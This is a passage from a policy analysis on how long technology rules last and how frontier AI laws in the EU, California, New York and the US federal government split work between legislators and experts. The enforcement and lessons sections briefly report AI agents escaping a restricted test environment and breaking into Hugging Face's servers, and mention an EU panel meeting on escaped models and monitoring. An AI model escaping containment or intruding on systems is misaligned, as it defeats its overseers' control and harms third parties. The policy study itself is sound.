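| Half-second rule, 2012 | Trading firms, exchanges | European Parliament | New directive | 0 | Negotiators dropped it in 2014 |
| EU algorithmic trading rules, 2018 | Trading firms, exchanges | Governments and Parliament; Commission, ESMA and exchanges for numbers | Amended technical standards | Nearly 9 | In force |
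| US price bands, 2013 | Exchanges | SEC and exchanges | Exchange rules that the SEC approves | 13 | In force |
| Consolidated Audit Trail, 2012 | Exchanges, brokers | SEC | New SEC rule | 14 | In force; the SEC proposes to take it over |
| Regulation AT, 2015 | Trading firms, exchanges | CFTC | New CFTC rule | 0 | The CFTC withdrew it in 2020 |
| Indecency ban, 1996 | Engineers, online services | Congress | New statute | 0 | The Supreme Court struck it down in 1997 |
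| Second online ban, 1998 | Engineers, online services | Congress | New statute | 0 | Courts never let it take effect |
| Section 230, 1996 | Engineers, online services | Congress, then judges | New statute | 30 | In force; Congress narrowed it in 2018 |
| Copyright safe harbour, 1998 | Copyright owners, online services | Congress, on terms the industries negotiated | New statute | 28 | In force |
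| Digital-lock exemptions, 2000 | Users, copyright owners | Librarian of Congress, on the Register's advice | New decision every three years | 26 | In force |
| Children's privacy act, 1998 | Online services | Congress; FTC for details | New FTC rule | 28 | In force |

Five of the seven failures happened before any authority had enforced the rule. The other two, key escrow and Dual_EC_DRBG, operated for some years before ending. Factors that help a rule last once people follow it therefore cannot explain why the first five never started.

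### Revision without a new statute

Of the 16 rules that took effect, officials could revise 13 without a new law, and 11 of those lasted. Only legislators could change the other three (the EU law on GMO releases, Section 230 and the copyright safe harbour), and all three lasted. Easy revision therefore doesn't predict survival in this sample. It also makes a rule easier to abandon, since officials gave up key escrow and Dual_EC_DRBG without a legislative vote.

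Easy revision does help a rule keep up with the technology. The British laboratory regulations fit this explanation best, because ministers have repeatedly replaced or amended them since 1978 without needing a new Act of Parliament. Section 230 fits worst, because Congress gave nobody the power to update it and has significantly cut its protection only once in thirty years. Judges did some of the updating by deciding how far that protection reached.

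### A decider separate from the interested experts

AES is the best evidence for separating the decision from the experts, because NIST chose among competing designs from outside the agency. Key escrow also supports the idea, as a case without that separation, since the agencies that wanted to read messages also designed the system for reading them.

The older Data Encryption Standard fits this explanation worst. It lasted 24 years even though the NSA, which had an interest in codes it could break, helped shape it. Banks needed a method that other banks also used, so a poor common standard was more useful to them than a better one that nobody else had adopted.

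Formally separating experts from decision-makers also achieves little when the decision-makers cannot check the experts' work. NIST had the authority to reject Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 but relied on the NSA's expertise.

### Duties in the statute, numbers elsewhere

The European trading rules come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same legislators regulated the same technology in the same directive. They dropped the half-second rule, whose number they had chosen themselves. They kept the duty to have suitable tick sizes but left the figures to ESMA and the Commission, which corrected the table about a year after it took effect. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges had lobbied against the half-second rule.

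The copyright safe harbour fits the pattern worst. Congress wrote into the statute that a service must restore a disputed file after 10 to 14 business days, and that figure was unchanged 28 years later. The period is based on how long a copyright owner needs to go to court, which does not depend on computer speed. Officials using delegated power set the 56-bit limit on encryption exports, and a purpose-built machine broke a key of that length within two years. The kind of number seems to matter at least as much as who wrote it. Legislators can safely set a deadline for paperwork in a statute, but someone must be able to update a figure that depends on computer speed.

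### Industry support

Section 230 is the best example of a rule that lasted because industry defended it. Congress narrowed it only after the largest internet companies stopped objecting.

The EU law on GMO releases fits this explanation worst. Industry had misgivings about it from the start, yet it has lasted 36 years. Organic growers and sellers of GMO-free food benefited from it, but the industry that had to comply would gladly have replaced it.

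Opposition accounts for the failed arrangements more fully than support accounts for the ones that lasted. Software companies resisted key escrow, and trading firms and exchanges resisted the half-second rule and Regulation AT. Key escrow and the indecency ban also relied on people who were unwilling or unable to comply.

### Hazards smaller than feared

Recombinant DNA fits this explanation best. Once specialists judged an epidemic unlikely, NIH could relax its Guidelines and few people had reason to fight them, which helps explain why they lasted. The same judgment also weakened the case for the 1977 and 1978 bills, which did not pass.

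The encryption standards fit this explanation worst, because the risk that someone would break a cipher grew every year as computers became faster. The system for setting them lasted anyway, since NIST could replace a cipher before most users were harmed.

None of the five explanations covers every row. The durable rules fall roughly into two groups. NIH, British ministers, NIST and the FTC kept changing their rules, which improved as people learned more. The EU release law, Section 230 and the copyright safe harbour also pass the ten-year test, but they did not improve in this way and lasted mostly because legislators could not agree on a replacement.

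### Does scheduling a review help?

Legislators can try to move a rule into the first group by ordering a review in advance. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had done this successfully. They collected 32 federal initiatives for re-examining existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They checked whether each one had affected the substance of rules, and whether it combined a commitment to reconsider the rule with an organised effort to collect new evidence.

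More than half of the programmes failed on the first question. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and his co-authors could not confirm that any of the reviews had happened. Some of the other failed programmes changed rules without studying their effects. Others studied effects without changing any rules. One of these produced a series of reports on highway safety, but officials could not recall using them to adjust a rule. Five programmes passed, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed.

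The arrangement for air pollution was the most developed. In 1977 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. Staff summarise the research and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider changing the limit. The agency often missed the deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. But by 2010 it had completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. The rule on airborne particles first targeted visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, then those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the coming reviews.

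That research money matters because nobody has much reason to pay for a study when officials treat the decision as final. With a fixed review date, scientists and funders know when their results will be considered.

In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked apart from those who changed the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration licenses aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics had accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. No agency in the main cases asked for such an arrangement. Officials told McCray's team that they barely had the resources to write new rules, and a regulator that keeps changing its mind may look weak. The survey was preliminary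 and relied partly on informal enquiries, so it may have missed programmes. It also did not measure whether planned revision made rules better.

Large-scale evidence on review clauses is less encouraging:

- *United Kingdom.* Departments normally have to review regulations with a significant effect on business within five years, and they complete fewer than 40% of these reviews on time, according to Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* Stephen Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the reviews, so he knows the system well and has an interest in promoting it. RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) put the backlog at 47, the same as five months earlier. The HSE, which enforces the laboratory rules on genetic modification, had cleared its share, while the department for science and technology had four overdue.
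- *Australia.* Departments complete close to 100% of required reviews. Gibson and Kenche credit pressure from the Prime Minister on late ministers, on the word of the official who runs the system. Australia also demands reviews of fewer rules.
- *European Union.* The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) found that 69 of 85 reviews by four Commission departments were late, and that the average delay was just over a year. Within six months of receiving 77 of the Commission's reports, the Parliament had responded to 17 and the Council to 27, though both could still use a report later.

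A finished review may also change nothing. In a November 2013 review, the Commission acknowledged that the official test for car emissions might not reflect real driving. Two months later, its impact assessment for a new emissions law did not take this into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal, over cars that polluted far more on the road than in tests, broke out in September 2015. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) reports many British cases in which a review recommended an amendment on good evidence and no one acted on it.

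These studies, which count reviews and delays, show that a review clause needs a named person with the time, data and authority to act on the result. The procedure for digital-lock exemptions meets that condition because the Librarian of Congress must decide on them every three years.

### Do expiry dates work better?

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators than a review clause. In the United States, either house or the president can usually block the repeal of a permanent statute, whereas renewing a temporary one requires all three to agree. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces this argument to the first Congress, where Elbridge Gerry warned that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a law with no end date. Gersen thinks expiry dates suit newly recognised risks because they bring legislators back to the subject when more is known.

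Legislators renew some expiring laws and let others lapse. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. In March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, its main response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither outcome is evidence that members had learned anything in the meantime.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of legislation in Israel's first parliament to 15.41% in its nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied expired, but he found little sign that legislators used them as experiments. WFD (2022), a British foundation that works with parliaments, says, however, that sunset clauses often fail to limit the continuation of emergency laws. Both findings could hold if governments defend emergency powers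 harder than ordinary temporary measures.

A comparison of all fifty American states, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than other kinds of review did, but it did not measure whether states removed the right rules. Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study by one of its own researchers, who estimated that sunset laws for state agencies raised economic output per person by 27% to 60% over time. It is hard to believe that reviewing agencies alone produced gains that large, and states with these laws probably differed in other ways. The study also concluded, more plausibly, that a sunset clause works only if the threat of expiry is credible and the legislature has the capacity to review what is expiring.

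Expiry dates may also help a bill pass. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with such provisions are more likely to become law. The 1978 DNA bill never reached the floor, even though it would have lasted only two years.

### When a lasting rule is a bad one

The Data Encryption Standard passed the ten-year test even though its key was too short from the start. The EU's release law also passed, because governments could not agree on a change. It kept edited plants off the market for years, though people who want strict control of modified crops regard that as a success.

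Flexible rules carry the opposite danger, because officials who can revise a rule quickly can also weaken it quickly when an industry asks. European exchanges, for example, must still limit the number of orders per trade, but they set weak limits. In the delegation model, they correspond to an expert whose goals differ greatly from the legislature's and who faces no effective minimum standard.

The direction of past revisions gives a rough indication of whether a regulator was responding to evidence or to pressure. A regulator that sometimes tightens its rules and sometimes relaxes them, as with American air pollution limits, is probably responding at least partly to evidence. The FTC has widened its children's privacy rule, and the British changes to the genetic modification rules in 1989 tightened some duties while relaxing others. NIH's early revisions mostly relaxed restrictions, which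 would look suspicious if the evidence on *E. coli* K-12 had not increasingly supported doing so.

### What a better comparison would need

Seventeen of the 21 rows in the table are American. The two bans on sexual material online were subject to a constitution that is unusually protective of speech, and one of them might have lasted in a country with weaker judicial review. Newer rules have also had less time to fail. All four technologies attracted famous disputes, so the sample leaves out technical rules that officials wrote and revised without public attention.

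The explanations also overlap, because the British regulations, the wiretap law, the children's privacy act and the EU trading rules all combine duties in a statute with details that others can revise. We therefore cannot separate the two effects in these cases. Comparing laws from the same bill helps a little. For example, the second online ban and the children's privacy act passed together in October 1998, but the ban restricted speech while the privacy act mainly restricted data collection.

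Researchers could do better by starting from the statute book instead of famous cases. They would take every technical provision that several legislatures passed or rejected over the same few years, and record who held the technical knowledge, who decided and who could revise the provision. The people recording this should not know what later happened to the provisions. Others would follow each provision until a court struck it down, a legislature repealed it or it lapsed, and note the direction of every revision. McCray and colleagues suggested extending their survey to the European Union or Japan, which would reduce the bias toward American cases.

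An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a pilot in which inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, would periodically check the costs and benefits of major rules. If the government chose the rules at random, researchers could compare them with similar unreviewed rules.

An easier approximation is already possible in Britain. Whether a regulation there needs a statutory review depends largely on whether its expected effect on business exceeds £5 million a year. Rules just above and just below that line should be similar, so a difference in how often ministers later amend them would suggest the duty to review has an effect. But departments estimate the figure themselves and may prefer one just under the line. With so many reviews late or missing, a small difference would also be hard to interpret.

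## How do frontier AI laws divide the work between legislators and experts?

By December 2026 the European Union had a binding law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The United States had state laws, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and three rival proposals in Congress. All of these texts leave the details of how to make a model safe to officials, expert panels, auditors or the companies themselves, but they give them very different powers.

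Legislators must also say which models a law covers, and most have relied on the amount of computing used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. A company using 10,000 specialised chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. A company can calculate this total before training starts, but nobody can do the same for a model's dangers. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the recitals to the EU's law, companies are expected to know in advance that they will pass its threshold, because training takes so much planning.

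### A European threshold that officials can change

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold was unchanged in the July 2026 text of the act (European Commission, *Article 51*). A provider whose model passes it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception.

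The legislators set the threshold but gave the Commission two ways to depart from it. The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary, for example when better algorithms or chips have made the figure misleading. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering criteria such as the model's size, the size of its training data, and its number of registered users.

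The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model only in words, and the Commission added a figure in its guidelines. Its 2025 consultation paper suggested 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold within months without a legislative vote, since guidelines only state how it interprets the law.

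### Sixty independent experts

The act also created a scientific panel to advise the European Commission's AI Office and help it enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts on renewable two-year terms. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publicly declare their interests. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or its partners in the European Economic Area.

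The EU's scientific panel of independent experts has one strong power, the "qualified alert". A majority of its members, 31 out of 60, can send one to the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and ask for changes, or designate the model as a systemic risk. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a company, but the AI Office may refuse.

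These rules protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and helps run the secretariat. It pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. But the panel must publish its opinions, except for confidential material, so outsiders can see when the Commission ignores them.

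The European Commission announced the members of its AI scientific panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. By October the panel was holding a special meeting on models that had escaped control and on the difficulty of monitoring newer ones, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the methods to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups and revised the text over several rounds, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have to show compliance in some other way. Without an amendment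 to the act, the AI Office can invite changes to the code, and the Commission can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

Each layer adds detail to the one above it. Commitment 8 of the code, for example, covers who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. One of its measures divides the job into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study on how to interpret the commitment, turned that measure into a checklist.

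The EU's code of practice leaves the final decisions about acceptable risk to companies. Each signatory must write its own safety framework and justify the level of risk it is willing to accept. The AI Office can question that justification, but neither the Parliament nor the experts who drafted the code set a common limit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then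 and now expected companies to have their documents ready.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's powers to respond were unclear because the act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation that described this gap and found only about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The Commission can hire more people, but only the legislature can change which activities the act covers.

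In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners asked the Commission to move on to evaluations, withdrawals and fines. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results.

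The legislature has amended the act once, through the AI Omnibus. This package postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The package also banned AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It did not change the 10^25 threshold.

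### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model annually by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

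Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on what to do instead.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It also advised against setting thresholds by computing power alone, and said that governments should be able to change both the threshold and what it measures. The report took no position on particular bills, but State Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure duties to a new bill, SB 53, the following month. That is better evidence of influence than anyone has found for most of the Office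 of Technology Assessment's studies, although Wiener also knew that the governor had already vetoed a stricter bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. A "frontier model" is still one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law's main duties are:

- *Framework.* Developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and review that framework at least once a year.
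- *Transparency report.* A developer must publish information about a new frontier model when it releases it.
- *Incidents.* Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- *Whistleblowers.* Companies may not punish certain employees for disclosing a catastrophic danger.

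Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. But the company, acting as the expert, decides what the framework requires. The law sets no minimum standard for that decision and relies on publicity to discourage a bad choice.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the threshold, by passing a bill. SB 1047 would have let officials change it themselves, so California's more lenient law is also harder to update.

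### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to follow California's law, and it applies from 1 January 2027. The act shares California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report on them each year, which gives one body a continuing reason to learn the subject.

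Illinois legislators passed a third bill of this kind, SB 315. It appears to have become law, since *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states that have enacted such statutes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature, finds that all three measures require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and protect whistleblowers.

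### The White House accord

The federal government long opposed these state efforts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this to fear that regulation would slow AI development. Then, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026), in which Congress took no part.

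A White House task force manages the accord under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The president can dismiss either of them at will, in the chairman's case because of the Supreme Court's June decision on the commission. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted a charter by mid-October.

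On 3 December the task force and the companies set dates for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies will thus choose their auditors before anyone has written the minimum standards for the controls, which are due by 31 January.

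Two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups had warned about this kind of arrangement in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits. They called voluntary commitments a step forward but noted that these go only as far as the companies allow.

According to ARI's blueprint, the Trump administration also regularly prevents companies from releasing frontier models outside the accord, using criteria it has not specified. Officials therefore exercise wide discretion over releases, and no frontier AI statute sets their aims or limits.

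| | Fixed in the text | Left to others | Who advises or checks | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties, fines, 10^25 default | Methods, to the code of practice and the companies | Scientific panel, AI Office | Commission for the threshold; legislature for the duties |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure duties, 10^26, $500 million | Safety measures, to the companies | Department of Technology, on definitions | Legislature |
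| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosure duties, 10^26, $500 million | Safety measures, to the companies | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Legislature for the duties |
| White House accord | Goals and dates | Standards for internal controls | Auditors hired by the companies | White House and the companies |

### Three proposals in Congress

By 17 September 2026 House committees had approved 11 AI bills, none of which had reached the floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. Committees had approved the recombinant DNA bills of 1977 and 1978 too. In early December three more ambitious proposals on frontier AI were on the table, and none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills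 yet*, compare them:

- *FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Independent verification organisations would check models. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- *MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. A company would need approval before it released an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.
- *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models did to third parties.

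SAFE AI delegates the most to experts. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which developed within NIST, to limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft specifies these powers but leaves specialists to set the numbers. Courts now look for discretion that Congress has expressly granted, so this explicit wording would help the center defend its rules.

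Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that the law should be able to adapt as the technology changes. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues, who favour the bill, consider its biggest problem. But the commerce secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

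Within six months, the proposals also came to override less state law. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says the draft could have overridden all three state frontier laws. Over the summer the two lawmakers replaced it with the first FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden only new state laws on matters such as audits and incident reports, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. Trahan's revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

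According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, the summer version of FRONTIER would have had the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent of the companies it checked. The bill also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, set up a public register of large frontier developers and required them to disclose their owners, at least to the Commerce Department.

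### Models that fall below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He did not give a figure for each model, so this section uses two invented examples, of 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^24 operations.

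| Law or bill | Threshold, in operations | Model at 5 × 10^25 | Model at 8 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Covered | Only if the Commission designates it |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, and $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |
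| Federal evaluation bill of 2025 | 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row comes from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which describes a bill that would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. The bill's sponsors set the threshold high to cover only frontier models, but a frontier model could now fall below it and go untested.

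Two details of California's SB 53 soften this result. The law counts the computation used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers. If Kaplan's figures leave out some of that computation, a few models might exceed the threshold after all. The law also applies some duties to the company rather than to individual models. A developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer, and its covered employees keep their whistleblower protections, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold.

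A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations. Three years later, a model just under that threshold would be as capable as one that took 27 times as much computing with 2023 methods, or 2.7 × 10^27 operations. An ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about two years and one month, and would then fall below the European threshold too.

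Faster computers could only make a 56-bit encryption key weaker, but a training threshold can fail in two ways. Better algorithms allow dangerous models to fall below it, while cheaper chips push more ordinary models over it. Lowering the threshold catches the dangerous models but also covers more ordinary ones. This is a reason to combine computing with revenue, as California does, or with a judgement about capabilities, as the EU does. Revenue doesn't help when the model itself falls below the threshold, so of these laws only the EU's lets officials cover a small but dangerous model without new legislation, provided they notice it.

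Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on those estimates might have listed models that the law didn't cover. The company that runs the chips can easily count the computation, but everyone else needs access to its records.

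## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

Writers on AI regulation have looked for lessons in steamboats, printing presses and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Critics often object that the two technologies differ too much. Hatz answers that an old case can still warn against policies that failed and make a radical proposal easier to discuss. The histories of DNA, codes, share trading and the internet can help in the same ways. A lesson can still be useful when the older technology differs from frontier AI, but the difference may remove the condition the lesson depended on.

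### Expertise, oversight and revision

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that rules for a new technology succeed only if they combine technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. One of its examples is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag and limited speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Members of Parliament had proposed both 60 and 100 yards, each as a minimum and as a maximum. They were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the Act also applied to the one-ton motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament dropped the flag in 1896. The rule easily passes the ten-year test, though hardly anyone now defends it.

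The four cases support Lindsey on adaptation, since the rules that improved were mostly those that officials kept revising. His point about expertise held when the expert had no stake in a bad answer, or when rivals could check the expert's work. But NSA knew more about codes than anyone, and it shaped both key escrow and the random-number generator with a hidden key. Central oversight has the weakest support, because Cambridge's eight citizens improved on the national rules and Section 230 has lasted thirty years without an overseer.

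Lindsey also found a flaw in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, which covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Starting in 2027, officials could have changed the compute threshold, but they could not have lowered the cost threshold. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had projected that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. Officials could have raised the compute threshold to exempt expensive models, but the power to revise it would have been of little use for covering cheaper ones, because the bill would still have excluded any model that cost $100 million or less to train.

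### Leaving it to general law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should mostly leave new technologies alone because judges can already apply general rules on negligence, fraud, contract and property to new facts case by case. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to plan for everyone is scattered among individuals. Some of it does not exist until a person has to choose, as when a new homeowner decides how much fire insurance to buy. Dickinson adds that large firms shape the laws meant to restrain them, and that agencies face so many procedural demands that they stop updating their rules. He would let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm.

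Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is the best evidence that a general law can cover a technology legislators have not considered. Its general duty on employers applied to genetics laboratories before Parliament had considered genetic engineering. But the Act also had inspectors to enforce it, and scientists still needed a specialist committee to tell them which precautions were enough.

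Judges applying general law did worse in the 1995 Prodigy case, when an ordinary libel rule gave online services a reason to stop removing offensive posts. Dickinson objects to the remedy, Section 230, because it protects online businesses but not offline ones. That is a fair criticism of what the section became, but without Section 230 the courts would have had to fix their own rule.

Waiting for harm also works only if victims know about it. People whose messages an agency could read through a rigged random-number generator had no way to find out and sue. Lawsuits could not have set Europe's tick sizes either, because no single trader lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Dickinson compares the fear of AI to past panics over novels, comic books and elevators. His comparison fits the student's study of "cyberporn" well, but it fits AI less well after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke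 into Hugging Face's servers. By his own test, that is the kind of harm that justifies a response.

### Leaving it to everyone else

Kreps thinks Congress seldom needs to write new law. In her account, Congress does so when no existing law fits, as with nuclear weapons in 1946, and otherwise scientists, agencies, journalists, investors and users keep a technology in check. For example, in 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. The specialist Stefan Berteau published how it worked, almost 70,000 people signed a petition, and advertisers withdrew their support. Facebook soon let users turn Beacon off, and later shut Beacon down and paid $9.5 million to settle a lawsuit.

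The record partly supports her. The biologists' pause, the cryptographers' attacks on weak ciphers and the quick debunking of the student's study all happened without a statute. But "seldom" doesn't fit Congress between 1987 and 1998, when it passed laws on computer security, wiretaps, indecency, copyright and children's privacy.

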